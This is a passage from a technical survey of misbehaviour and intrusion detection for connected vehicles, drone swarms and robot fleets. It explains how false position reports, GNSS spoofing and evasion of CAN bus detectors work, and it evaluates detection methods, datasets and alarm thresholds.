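The simplest checks need only a single message. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Misbehaviour Detection and Reporting to Misbehaviour Authority* (2021), a white paper from an association of carmakers and suppliers, lists the main ones. The sender should be within radio range, its reported position should be on a road and not inside a building, and its reported speed should be possible for a vehicle.

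The next checks compare successive messages from the same sender. The distance between two positions should fit the reported speed, the direction of movement should fit the reported heading, and the change in speed should be physically possible. A receiver can also track each sender with a Kalman filter and compare every new message with the filter's prediction.

If a sender's last two positions are 40 m apart and the messages 0.1 seconds apart, the implied speed is 400 m/s and the message fails the check. But suppose a car reports its true speed of 20 m/s, while its false position moves a further 0.2 m ahead of the true one with each message. Successive positions are then 2.2 m apart instead of 2 m, which implies 22 m/s. If the receiver tolerates a difference of 3 m/s between the implied and reported speeds, every message passes. After a minute and 600 messages, the false position is 120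 m ahead of the car.

The receiver needs some tolerance because even honestly reported positions contain errors. An error of 0.15 m in each of two positions can change the implied speed by 3 m/s if they are 0.1 seconds apart. Over ten seconds, the same errors change it by 0.03 m/s, so a comparison over a longer period would reveal a discrepancy between the reported and implied speeds. This doesn't help if the sender also reports a speed of 22 m/s to match the positions, because the messages then agree with each other and only data from an independent source can contradict them.

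A single failed check may just result from a bad satellite position fix. In one version, each check returns a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (no sign of misbehaviour), allowing for the accuracy the sender reports for its measurements. An attacker could report poor accuracy to get false data accepted, so a receiver should limit this allowance. Software then combines the results. The simplest rule reports a sender as soon as one result falls below a threshold. Another uses the sender's last few messages together, and a third treats the sender as untrustworthy for a period that depends on how serious the failure was.

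The French research project SCA compared such rules with learned classifiers in simulation. Some of the classifiers did slightly better, but they took about 800 times as long to run and needed a large, reliable training set. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium therefore considered well-calibrated checks with the third rule better suited to early deployment.

### Sensors, radio signals and neighbours

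A receiver can use its own radar, lidar and cameras to detect false position reports, even when they are consistent with one another. If honestly reported positions normally lie within 5 m of the radar measurement, the drifting position in the example exceeds that limit at the 26th message, after 2.6 seconds. The receiver must be sure that its sensors had a clear view, because a lorry in the way could hide a vehicle from the radar. The check also fails for vehicles out of sight.

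Signal strength can provide some evidence even then. Radio signals weaken with distance, so a message that arrives very strongly probably did not come from 300 m away. *Physical Layer Plausibility Checks* tested three such checks against forged positions. Two had much higher detection rates and precision than earlier checks based on message contents. Buildings and other vehicles also weaken signals, and an attacker can change the transmission power, so signal strength is better as supporting evidence than as the only evidence.

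The receiver can also check a report against other vehicles' observations. If three cars near a junction share lists of detected objects and none includes a vehicle reported in the middle of the junction, that vehicle probably does not exist. Gaber and colleagues describe an earlier system, MISO-V, that uses neighbours' observations for this check. In a simulated T-junction, rejecting the non-existent vehicle changed the receiving car's decision. Neighbours' observations can cover areas hidden around corners, but the neighbours may also send false reports.

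### Reports to a central authority

A car that detects a false message can ignore it, but the sender can keep deceiving others. The car therefore sends a report to a misbehaviour authority, part of the system that manages certificates. The authority combines reports about the same sender, classifies the sender as faulty, malicious or genuine, and decides how to respond. In serious cases it can have the sender's credentials revoked. The certificate system then stops issuing new certificates to that vehicle or tells other vehicles to reject its existing ones.

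This process is too slow to affect an immediate braking decision. The car sends its report when it has a suitable connection and doesn't wait for an answer, so it has to decide for itself how to treat the suspicious message.

The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium requires a report to contain enough evidence for the authority to repeat the check and get the same result. In the 400 m/s case, the two signed messages are enough. The reporting car signs the report so that the authority knows it comes from an authorised vehicle. The car also encrypts the report because it contains other people's positions.

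Privacy protections complicate revocation. Vehicles regularly change their short-term certificates (pseudonyms) so that nobody can track them. The consortium's requirements also prevent the misbehaviour authority from linking a pseudonym to a vehicle's long-term identity. The authority therefore needs help from other parts of the certificate system to exclude a vehicle rather than just one of its pseudonyms. When the white paper came out, researchers had evaluated this central analysis only in simulation, and field tests of the onboard part had just begun.

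### The VeReMi datasets

Researchers cannot realistically send false positions to cars on public roads, so most studies of misbehaviour detection use simulated traffic. *VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) introduced the first public dataset for comparing detectors. The dataset uses 100-second excerpts from a traffic model of Luxembourg and simulates the radio messages, including the effect of buildings on reception. Each simulated vehicle has a log of the messages it received, and a separate file records the true positions and which vehicles were attackers. The dataset contains 225 simulations, with between 35 and 519 vehicles each.

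The attackers falsify only positions. They send a fixed position, a random one, the true position plus a fixed or random offset, or positions that suddenly stop changing as if the car had halted. The researchers found that a check on radio range and a check on speed caught different attacks, as one would expect, because a random position usually implies an impossible speed but a fixed offset leaves the movement between messages unchanged. The fixed offset in VeReMi is about 290 m, which may put the reported position outside the receiver's radio range. An offset of 20 m usually would not.

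Two later releases added more attacks, as well as sensor errors that no attack caused. The table draws on VeReMi's *Datasets*, the project's own comparison, and its pages on each release.

| | VeReMi (2018) | VeReMi Extension (2020) | VeReMi NextGen (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated traffic | Luxembourg | Luxembourg | Ingolstadt, city and highway |
| What attackers falsify | Position | Position, speed, timing, identity | Also heading and acceleration |
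| Share of attackers | 10, 20 or 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Errors in honest sensors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signal strength | Yes | No | No |

These datasets contain so many attackers that precision measured on them is a poor predictor of precision on the road. The later releases also lack signal strength, so researchers can't use them to test the radio checks. The Extension has no labels, so researchers have to create their own by comparing messages with the true values, as *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) did. If papers label the messages differently, their scores can be hard to compare.

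In VeReMi NextGen, the training and test data come from different parts of the city, so a detector cannot score well just by learning the roads. VeReMi NextGen reports that its attacks are harder to detect than those in the Extension. All 15 attack types appear in both sets, so researchers who want to measure performance on unseen attacks have to leave some types out of training themselves. None of the three releases lists a slowly growing offset like the one in the worked example. If somebody added one to NextGen, its first messages would count as legitimate, because the labels mark only deviations above a set size.

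### Missing data, real traffic and knock-on effects

Simulated logs are also more complete than real ones, which have missing values when messages are lost, equipment fails or signals are blocked. Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, removed up to 20% of the values from VeReMi data to test how well detectors work with incomplete data. Their detector learns from rewards for correct decisions and penalties for wrong ones, with a larger penalty for a missed attack than for a false alarm. With 20% of values missing at random, it reached an F1 of 0.88 on attacks that report a constant false position and 0.86 on attacks that report random ones. It clearly outperformed XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees.

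The result changed when an attacker exploited the gaps. Sedar and Kalalas assumed an attacker who knows the averages and spread of normal data but not the detector's internal settings. When false values that looked statistically normal filled the existing gaps, their detector proved highly susceptible to the attack. It coped better than XGBoost when the attacker created the gaps. A sensible precaution is to keep a record of which values were missing and to give less weight to anything that later fills them. (Training can be attacked as well: Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, poisoned federated training on the VeReMi Extension, a subject for a later section.)

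Recordings of real V2X traffic are becoming available. *CAMASA* (2026) contains messages that roadside stations received from production vehicles, mostly Volkswagens with factory-fitted V2X. The messages include positions, speeds, steering angles and brake use. Coverage depends on where the stations are and how many passing cars have V2X. Researchers can use such recordings to measure how often a check wrongly flags a car, which a simulation can only approximate. The recordings are less useful for measuring detection rates, because that requires knowing which messages are false.

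A recorded log, whether real or simulated, cannot show what happens after a car acts on a false message. Gaber and colleagues therefore built a simulation in which cars react to the messages they receive. It includes 76 types of attack, such as false reports of non-existent vehicles or emergency braking. In the main tests, 374 of 1,870 vehicles were attackers, and 150 of the others could change speed in response to messages. All nine groups of attacks led to speed commands based on false messages.

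In one sequence, a car reacted to a false message and then truthfully broadcast its new movement, which influenced another car. No misbehaviour check should flag the second message, because it is true, so the false message has to be caught at the first car. But the simulation probably exaggerates the danger, because the researchers turned off the simulator's normal safe-distance check while cars were following such commands.

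### Colluding and invented neighbours

Several attackers can support each other's false reports, and the result of a simple majority vote then depends on who happens to be nearby. Some schemes handle this especially badly, such as HTEMD, a detector from 2024. It becomes less certain when reports conflict, so attackers who all report the same thing make it more confident.

*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) presents CREST, a method that limits the influence of such groups. A car that receives reports of an accident ahead weights each one by the sender's trust score, the sender's distance from the event and the report's age. If the difference between the evidence for and against the accident is below a threshold, the car waits for more reports. If the difference is still too small when the car reaches the location, it follows a rule chosen in advance, such as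 acting on its best guess.

A report can change the margin by at most its weight. To turn a correct decision into a wrong one, attackers must move the margin from the threshold on one side to the threshold on the other, so their weights must add up to at least twice the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, that takes six attackers with a weight of 0.1 each, or two with a weight of 0.3 each.

The protection therefore depends on keeping attackers' trust low. Cars that witness an event themselves compare other cars' reports with what they saw and send the results to a central authority, which updates the trust scores. A false report lowers a car's score more than a true one raises it. Attackers could also give each other good ratings, so the authority compares each rating with a median. It gives credible witnesses more weight in that median, because an ordinary median fails once attackers are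 in the majority locally.

In simulations with 14 kinds of attack, CREST had a decision error of 0.051, compared with 0.106 and 0.162 for two earlier systems. The attacks included attackers who behave well until they are trusted and false positions, which matter because CREST gives more weight to nearby senders. Abasıkeleş-Turgut fixed the test plan before running the simulations and tuned all the systems in the same way, which makes the comparison more convincing than most. But in the simulations, every message within range arrived and each vehicle had only one identity.

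The second assumption excludes the Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many vehicles. Privacy protection makes this attack easier if it gives a car several pseudonyms that are valid at the same time. The certificate system can limit how many are valid at once, and secure hardware can make it harder to use several together. Receivers can check whether two senders occupy the same space or whether a vehicle suddenly appears close by. Sensors help most, because radar cannot detect an invented car. A receiver can also avoid the problem by judging each sender only on its own messages, as in the rule the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium favoured. However, it then loses its neighbours' help with hazards out of sight.

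### False accusations

An attacker may also try to get an honest car excluded by falsely reporting it. Requiring signed evidence protects against the simplest version of this attack. An accuser who claims that a car jumped 40 m must supply two messages signed by that car, and cannot forge them without the car's key.

An accusation based on the accuser's sensors is harder to refute. If a car reports that its radar detected nothing where the victim claimed to be, the authority cannot repeat the measurement. It could wait for similar reports from other cars, but ten reports under ten pseudonyms may all come from one vehicle. Another part of the certificate system would have to confirm that the reporters are different vehicles without identifying them. Honest cars will also make mistakes, so the consortium wants the authority to withstand a certain number of false and missed reports.

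### False positions in robot fleets

A robot can also disrupt a delivery or taxi fleet by reporting a false position. A central planner usually gives each job to a nearby robot, so a robot that lies about its position can attract jobs and then not do them. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with real taxi demand from San Francisco. Attackers who kept their false positions close to the true ones were hard to detect from location data alone, but could still destabilise the service.

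The researchers' monitor also tracks each robot's performance, such as whether it completes its pickups and how often its jobs have to be reassigned. An attacker who makes a robot's position look plausible still cannot easily hide that a passenger is waiting. Removing the detected robots from planning made the service stable again. Like CREST, the method assumes that each robot has only one identity.

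A drone swarm may have no central planner, and each drone steers partly by the positions its neighbours report. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, found in simulation that giving one drone a false satellite position can make a different drone crash. In their example, one drone appears to be drifting away, and its neighbour moves towards it to keep the formation and hits an obstacle. Offsets of 5 to 10 m were enough, and defences for single drones often ignore errors of that size. They built a testing tool that searches for such cases before a mission, so that designers can change how strongly the drones prioritise keeping formation over avoiding obstacles.

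### When a whole swarm is shifted equally

Drones can detect a false position on one member by measuring the distances between them with short-range radio. If two drones report positions 15 m apart but the radio measures 5 m, at least one position is wrong. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, showed in August 2026 that this comparison fails if satellite spoofing shifts every drone's position equally. With reported positions *zᵢ* and *zⱼ* and a common shift *b*, the difference between two drones is:

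*(zᵢ + b) − (zⱼ + b) = zᵢ − zⱼ*

The shift cancels out, so the reported distances still match the measured ones. No detector that uses only these distances can find the shift, however sensitive it is. The whole formation then drifts off course without changing shape.

A single trusted anchor is enough to detect a common shift. An anchor is an absolute position estimate that doesn't depend on satellites, for example from a camera that recognises landmarks on the ground. If the satellite receiver puts a drone 10 m east of where the camera does, the 10 m difference does not cancel out.

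Park and Yoo simulated eight drones 5 m apart, with 200 runs for each condition. The table shows each detector's AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Detector | Shift of 2 cm/s | 5 cm/s | 20 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported against measured distances | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Whether all positions and distances can fit together | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Anchors | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Anchors and measured distances | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

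Slow shifts remain difficult because anchors drift too. Suppose an anchor can drift at a rate *γ* during a flight of length *T*. To avoid false alarms, the detector has to tolerate a discrepancy of *γT*. In the worst case, the drift also hides part of an attack that starts at time *tₛ* and grows at a rate *v*, leaving a discrepancy of *v(T − tₛ) − γT*. This exceeds *γT* only if

*v > 2γ / (1 − tₛ/T)*

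For an attack that starts a quarter of the way through the flight, the limit is 2.67*γ*. The simulations gave 2.66*γ*, plus about 1.3 cm/s because of noise. With an anchor that drifts at 1 cm/s, an attacker could shift the swarm at just under 4 cm/s without an alarm, or about 2.4 m in the remaining minute of an 80-second flight. Fixed radio beacons do not drift, so using them as anchors would leave only the 1.3 cm/s or so due to noise.

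Software can also use the anchors to find the drones' true positions. It reconstructs the shape of the formation from the measured distances, then fits it to the anchored drones to locate the others. This needs at least three trusted anchors that are not in a straight line, because otherwise the reconstructed formation could be a mirror image of the real one.

The researchers tested this recovery with eight simulated drones running the ArduPilot autopilot software, four of them with anchors. A shift of 20 cm/s moved the swarm about 10.1 m off course, and the autopilots' built-in checks raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs. The median error in the recovered positions was 0.33 m for drones with anchors and 0.39 m for those without. In a separate test with simulated camera images, the error for drones without anchors was 7.1 cm after a drift of 3.2 m.

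A purpose-built monitor that examined each drone's own filter residuals also detected the attack in all 20 runs at every speed from 2 to 20 cm/s, so the swarm can detect it without anchors. But the monitor raised a false alarm in one of ten harmless runs, and it cannot calculate the true position.

All these results come from simulations without real radio signals or aircraft. The attack is also hard to carry out, because one transmitter can shift at most nine receivers exactly equally, according to earlier research that Park and Yoo cite, and a larger swarm would require several coordinated transmitters. The defence has limits too. The camera anchor worked well only within about 4 m of the area with landmarks, and the measured distances between drones had to be genuine. The anchors may also be compromised. The recovery error was only 0.31 m when a quarter of them gave false positions, but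 it rose to 2.27 m when half did, because the software could no longer determine which half was correct.

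## Setting alarm thresholds and testing a detector

Most of the detectors described so far produce a score, and engineers must decide how high it has to be to trigger an alarm. This is hard because a car produces millions of messages an hour and hardly any belong to an attack. A CAN bus that carries 2,000 messages a second carries 7.2 million an hour. A detector that checks every message and wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless ones would raise about 720 false alarms an hour, or one every five seconds.

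### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

It is more useful to count by the hour of driving. The fleet of 100,000 cars in the earlier example drives 100,000 hours a day. Suppose that 10 of those hours contain an attack, and that the detector raises an alarm in 99% of the hours with an attack and in 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then produces about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 9%. In general,

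*precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)*

where *p* is the share of hours that contain an attack (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate.

Detecting every attack would barely improve precision, to 9.1%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to about 17%. To reach 90% precision, the detector could raise a false alarm in only one of about every 91,000 harmless hours. If it classified each message separately and every mistake caused an alarm, it could make only one mistake in about 650 billion messages.

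Ten attacks a day is an invented figure and probably far too high for most fleets. With one attack a day, precision would be about 1%.

Published scores can hide this problem. In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) trained five detectors on the ROAD recordings. In their main test, 3.2% of the messages belonged to attacks. The detector based on XGBoost had a precision of about 93%, but it wrongly flagged 966 of 450,554 harmless messages. At that rate, a bus with 2,000 messages a second would produce more than 15,000 false alarms an hour. The detector with the fewest false alarms, a neural network, would raise about 6,000 an hour.

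Hossain and Moriano also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four counts of right and wrong decisions into a number between −1 and 1. Researchers often recommend it for data with few attacks, but it also depends on the base rate. XGBoost scored 0.91, but with the same error rates it would score 0.19 if only one message in 10,000 belonged to an attack.

### Grouping flags into alarms

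Requiring several flags before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms. The threshold filter in AUTOSAR's design can do this. At a false-positive rate of 0.01% per message, a bus with 2,000 messages a second produces a false flag every five seconds on average. If these flags are independent, several rarely occur within the same second.

| Flags needed within one second | False alarms |
|---|---|
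| 1 | 653 an hour |
| 2 | 63 an hour |
| 3 | 4 an hour |
| 4 | One in 5 hours |
| 5 | One in 123 hours |
| 6 | One in 3,700 hours |

If an attacker forges a message every 10 ms and the detector flags all of them, waiting for the sixth flag takes 50 ms. For a message sent ten times a second, such as the coolant temperature in ROAD, it takes half a second. The rule also needs a detector that recognises most of the forged messages. If the detector flags only 30% of them, it has about a 5% chance of flagging at least six of the ten messages in a given second, so the alarm may come many seconds late.

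The table is also too optimistic, because false flags in practice are not independent. A wheel slipping on ice can produce hundreds within a few seconds, and a software update can produce them for weeks. Grouping turns such a burst into one alarm, which saves analysts a lot of work, but the alarm is still false. Only tests on long, continuous drives show how often these false alarms occur.

### Requiring a second kind of evidence

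Suppose the car has a second detector that compares wheel speeds with the accelerometer. It detects 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless hours, ten times as often as the first detector. If the car reports an attack only when both detectors raise an alarm in the same hour, and their errors are independent, the false-positive rate falls to 0.001%. The fleet then has one false alarm a day instead of 100, and still detects 9.4 of the 10 attacks on average.

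The calculation depends heavily on the two detectors' false alarms being independent. If one in ten of the first detector's false alarms has a cause that also triggers the second, such as an icy road, the pair raises about 11 false alarms a day. Two detectors that examine the same data bytes will probably share many more causes of false alarms. A timing check and a motion model are a better pair, although an attack that triggers only one of them would go unreported. The alarm also has to wait for the slower detector.

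### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold removes false alarms but makes the detector miss more attacks. The trade-off varies by detector, so the figures for the two higher thresholds in this table are invented. The other figures follow from the example above.

| Rule | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Higher threshold (detects 90%) | 9 | 10 | 47% |
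| Much higher threshold (detects 70%) | 7 | 1 | 88% |
| Second detector, independent errors | 9.4 | 1 | 90% |
| Second detector, one in ten false alarms shared | 9.4 | 11 | 46% |

A higher threshold also delays the alarm if the score builds up gradually. In the earlier CUSUM example, a constant residual of 1.5 triggered the alarm at the sixth step. Doubling the threshold from 5 to 10 would postpone it to the eleventh.

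A detector can use a different threshold for each response. Saving a one-minute recording takes only 1.9 MB, so a car can do it on weak evidence. An analyst might spend 15 minutes on each alarm, so 100 false alarms a day would take about 25 hours of work. Any automatic reaction that changes how the car drives needs much stronger evidence, because the reaction can cause harm.

Engineers should choose thresholds using harmless drives that aren't used for training or the final test. Choosing them on the test data gives a best-case estimate of performance, as in the 2026 comparison by Koltai and colleagues.

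Measuring a low false alarm rate also takes a lot of driving. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* hours, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. The ROAD dataset contains about 3.5 hours of traffic. Even if all of it were harmless and the detector raised no alarms, the true rate could be as high as 0.86 false alarms an hour. Confirming a rate below one in 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours without a false alarm, and confirming one in 100,000 takes 300,000 hours. No research group has that much data, but the example fleet drives that many hours in three days. A carmaker can therefore measure the rate by installing the detector in customers' cars and recording its alarms without acting on them at first.

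### Separating training from testing

Consecutive CAN messages are very similar. A steering angle hardly changes in 10 ms, and an attacker who forces the speedometer to its maximum may send nearly the same bytes thousands of times. If researchers shuffle the messages before splitting them into training and test sets, most test messages will have near-copies in the training set. A detector can then score well by memorising the training messages. This problem, called leakage, inflates scores without any obvious sign.

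Hossain and Moriano divided ROAD in this way, using 70% of the messages for training and 30% for testing. Their false-positive rates are therefore likely to be underestimates, and they were already too high for practical use.

The remedy is to assign whole drives to either the training set or the test set before doing anything else, including calculating averages for scaling, because an average that includes the test drives leaks information about them into training. Testing on different cars of the same model is stricter, and testing on a different model is stricter still. A carmaker that trains a separate detector for each model may not need the last of these tests, but it does need to know whether a detector trained on twenty cars works on the thousands it sells to customers.

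To find out how well a detector detects new types of attack, researchers also have to leave one whole type out of training and test on it, as with the VeReMi datasets. They should repeat this for every type, because some are much easier to detect than others.

Tests work best when they change one condition at a time. If a detector does well on a new drive in the same car but badly on another car of the same model, engineers can look for the cause in the differences between the two cars. A test that changes the car, the season and the attack at once may be realistic, but if the detector does badly, engineers will struggle to tell which change was responsible.

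### Updates, weather and wear

Cars change after the detector's developers have finished training it. Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe this as concept drift. In their notation, *X* is the data and *Y* the correct label, and drift occurs when their joint distribution changes between one moment and the next:

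*Pₜ(X, Y) ≠ Pₜ₊₁(X, Y)*

Drift can be virtual or real. In virtual drift, the data change but their meaning does not. For example, a detector encounters far more wheel slip in its first winter, but the slip is as harmless as it was in summer. In real drift, the same data acquire a different meaning. A diagnostic command that only an attacker would have sent to a moving car may become routine after a software update. More varied training data can help with virtual drift, but real drift makes the old examples wrong, so somebody has to relabel or remove them.

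Wear changes a vehicle's normal readings gradually. A tyre that wears from 8 mm of tread to 2 mm loses 12 mm in diameter, so a typical car wheel then turns about 2% faster at the same road speed. A detector that compares wheel speeds with speeds from satellite positioning has to tolerate this difference, which lets an attacker falsify the speed by slightly more without triggering an alarm.

To test for drift, researchers have to train the detector on earlier months and test it on later ones, because in service it will run on data recorded after its training data. The later months should include at least one software update, a change of season and some visits to a workshop. Randomly mixing the months would let the detector train on data recorded later than some of its test data.

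### Delay and running cost

A detection rate doesn't show whether alarms come in time. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in a second, so an alarm two seconds after a forged steering command may come too late to prevent a crash and be useful only for investigating it. Researchers should measure the delay from the first forged message to the alarm and report the share of all attacks detected within, say, 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds. An average delay over only the detected attacks is misleading, because it can improve when the detector misses the difficult ones.

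A detector's speed on a laptop is also a poor guide to its speed in a car. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, calculate how quickly messages can arrive on a full bus. Fast classic CAN carries up to 8,929 average-sized messages a second, leaving 112 microseconds to process each one, while slow CAN carries up to 1,116, leaving 896 microseconds. A detector that keeps up with normal traffic may fall behind when an attacker floods the bus, so testers should include a full bus and report the longest processing time as well as the average. They should run the test on the intended ECU while it does its normal work, and measure memory use too.

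### What the public datasets contain

Few researchers can record attacks on several cars over several seasons, so most rely on public datasets. The main datasets differ in how well they support a sound test.

| Dataset | Vehicles | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Hacking | Hyundai Sonata | Flooding, random messages, forged gear and engine speed |
| Survival | Hyundai Sonata, Kia Soul, Chevrolet Spark | Flooding, random messages, overwritten values |
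| ROAD | One car, mostly on a test stand | Random messages, forged values, masquerade |
| can-train-and-test | Four cars from two manufacturers | Nine types, including flooding and forged gear |
| CIC-IoV-2024 | 2019 Ford | Flooding, forged values |
| HCRL-CAN-FD | 2021 Genesis G80 | Flooding, random messages, overwritten values |

The Car-Hacking dataset has been popular for years, but its drives are short and its few attacks are crude. For example, a detector can score almost perfectly on flooding by looking for the unknown identifier in the flooding messages, without learning how the car behaves.

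ROAD is considerably harder. It has 12 harmless recordings and 33 with attacks, which were verified to have physical effects on the car. But it covers only one car, and most of the data come from a test stand, without weather or traffic, though the harmless recordings include some street and highway driving. Its masquerade recordings were made by deleting the real unit's messages from recordings of ordinary injections, so they lack the interruption that some detectors look for when an attacker silences a unit. With only 33 attacks, even a detector that caught them all could have a true detection rate as low as 91% for attacks of this kind, at 95% confidence.

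The can-train-and-test dataset comes closest to the test design described above. It has separate test sets for known and unknown cars, each with known and unknown attacks, so researchers can see whether an unfamiliar car or an unfamiliar attack harms a detector more. An early version of *can-sleuth*, a study of how datasets influence results, calls the dataset promising and examines it alongside the Car-Hacking and Survival datasets. Kidmose, Kidmose and Meng (2025) later published an extended version of the study.

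The two newest datasets in the table cover more recent cars, and HCRL-CAN-FD uses CAN FD, a successor to classic CAN with longer messages. But their attacks are not necessarily harder to detect. In Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's tests, ordinary detectors based on decision trees classified both datasets with 100% accuracy, to three decimal places, so these datasets can't show whether a new detector is better than an old one.

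*On the Real-World Applicability of Automotive CAN Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lazeski, Zohner and colleagues, 2026) examines the reason for such scores. The researchers trained decision trees on common datasets because people can read the rules a tree learns. Many of the datasets contained only simple attacks that were easy to distinguish from normal traffic, and the trees had learned shortcuts specific to the dataset. The researchers then judged the rules against what a practical attacker could do, and concluded that high scores alone do not show that a detector is robust. They recommend combining machine learning with rules from the vehicle's specifications. The results are preliminary and cover only detectors that judge each message separately, so they may not apply to detectors that follow signals over time.

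### Small changes that hide an attack

An attacker who knows that a car has a learned detector can try to change forged messages just enough to get past it. To test a detector against this, researchers usually calculate how sensitive its output is to each input, then adjust the inputs in the direction that makes an error more likely. They also have to decide how much the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker has the detector itself. In a black-box test, the attacker has neither the detector nor data from the target car, so they build a substitute (a surrogate) and hope that changes that fool it will also fool the real detector.

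Hossain and Moriano tested their five detectors with changes of this kind. Four were based on decision trees (a single tree, a random forest, extra trees and XGBoost), and the fifth was a small neural network. Each used only a message's eight data bytes, not its identifier or timing. The researchers changed each byte by at most 1 or at most 5, on a scale from 0 to 255, and left the identifier and length unchanged. They calculated the changes with full knowledge of a neural network and reused them against the tree-based detectors.

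The table shows the share of attack messages that three of the detectors missed before and after changes of up to 5, calculated with the strongest of three methods.

| Attack | Random forest | Extra trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random messages | 0% → 33% | 0% → 0% | 2% → 4% |
| Speedometer at maximum | 3% → 53% | 3% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| Reversing lights forced on | 2% → 93% | 2% → 50% | 11% → 46% |
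| Reversing lights forced off | 44% → 99.7% | 43% → 99.7% | 63% → 86% |

The altered sets contain fewer messages than the originals for some attacks, so the comparison is approximate. This difference in size may be why the neural network appears to improve on the speedometer attack. Extra trees held up best among the tree-based detectors, but they were almost useless against the last attack.

The random forest's performance fell more than the neural network's, which is odd because the researchers had calculated the changes with a neural network. A plausible explanation is that the forged messages in an attack are so alike that a tree can isolate them with very narrow limits, and a shift of five steps is enough to cross those limits. Relying on such limits would be a shortcut of the sort that Lazeski and colleagues describe.

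Some of the other figures overstate the attacker's success, because Hossain and Moriano count every altered message that a detector misses as a success, even if the detector would have missed the original. With the simplest method, the tree-based detectors missed about 44% of altered messages in the attack that forces the reversing lights off, but they had already missed about 43% before the messages were altered. The neural network missed every altered message in the attack on the coolant temperature, but there were only six, and it had also missed all 88 originals. The study gives no missed-attack figures for false wheel speeds because no valid altered messages reached the detectors, so it does not show whether the detectors would resist such an attack.

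The researchers also altered harmless messages to provoke false alarms. At most 1.8% of the altered messages triggered one. The researchers considered this robust, but it is a high rate for an alarm system. At that rate, an attacker who altered 100 harmless messages a second could cause almost two false alarms a second and use them to distract analysts from something else.

### Would the altered messages still work?

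The study has two limits that matter for judging the danger. Few attackers would have full knowledge of a suitable neural network, and Hossain and Moriano do not claim that an altered message still has the physical effect the attacker wanted. If two bytes hold the speed at 0.01 km/h per step, as in the earlier decoding example, changing the lower byte by 5 shifts the speed by 0.05 km/h, but changing the upper byte by 5 shifts it by 12.8 km/h. If a single bit controls the reversing lights, a small change to its byte may undo what the attacker did to them. Many messages also contain a counter or a checksum, and the receiving ECU may reject a message if either is wrong.

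The percentages are also shares of messages, not of attacks. If the random forest misses 53% of the messages in the speedometer attack, and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses ten forged messages in a row is only about 0.2%. At 100 forged messages a second, the misses would delay detection by a few hundredths of a second. A detector that misses 99.7% of the messages would flag one about every three seconds at that rate, and analysts could hardly tell that flag from the thousands of false ones it produces every hour.

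A 2025 study of evasion on two public datasets took more account of the limits of a working bus. It examined how altering messages to evade detection affected the attack itself, and whether an attacker could prepare the altered messages in advance and send them at the right moment. Evasion was difficult under these conditions, and success depended strongly on the quality of the dataset, the detector and how much the attacker knew.

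The two studies are broadly compatible. Hossain and Moriano show how fragile a detector's decisions can be when the only limit on the attacker is the size of the changes, while the 2025 study is a better guide to what an attacker could do in a car. A carmaker needs both tests. The first takes little effort and can reveal a detector that relies on shortcuts. For the second, engineers should replay the altered messages to real ECUs on a test bench, check that the forged effect still occurs, and run the complete set of detectors because, for example, changing data bytes does not hide an extra message from a timing check. It also helps to measure how much harm an undetected attacker can do, as Quinonez and colleagues did for slow deviations under a motion model.

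### Training on altered messages

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered messages with the correct labels to the training data. In *CANEDERLI*, Marchiori and Conti (2024) compared two ways of doing this on the Survival dataset. They trained three types of neural network on data from each of the dataset's three cars, then attacked the networks with four methods at three strengths.

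In the first approach, fine-tuning, the researchers continued training a finished detector on altered messages. In the second, online training, they trained the detector on both normal and altered messages from the start. They generated new altered messages for every batch of training data and made the changes larger as training went on. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three types of network.

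| Training | Unaltered messages | Altered, white-box | Altered, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99–1.00 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.37–0.56 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.66–0.69 |
| Online | 0.99–1.00 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.62–0.67 |

Fine-tuning is useless in practice because the detector largely loses its ability to classify ordinary traffic. Online training avoids this problem and recovers most of the performance lost to white-box attacks.

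It did worse against black-box attacks, even though those attackers know less. Some of the loss may have little to do with evasion, because the altered messages in that test came from a different car, and detectors often do badly on another car's traffic even when nobody has altered it.

The good results also have limitations. The detectors faced the same four methods in training and testing, so the scores are weak evidence of how they would handle a new one. The researchers represented the data bytes as separate bits and allowed changes of up to 0.3. A real bus carries only zeros and ones, so some of the altered inputs may not correspond to any message an attacker could send. Finally, they balanced the dataset so that each attack was as common as normal traffic. Normal traffic is far more common on the road, so a detector with an F1 of 0.99 on this data could still raise far too many false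 alarms there.

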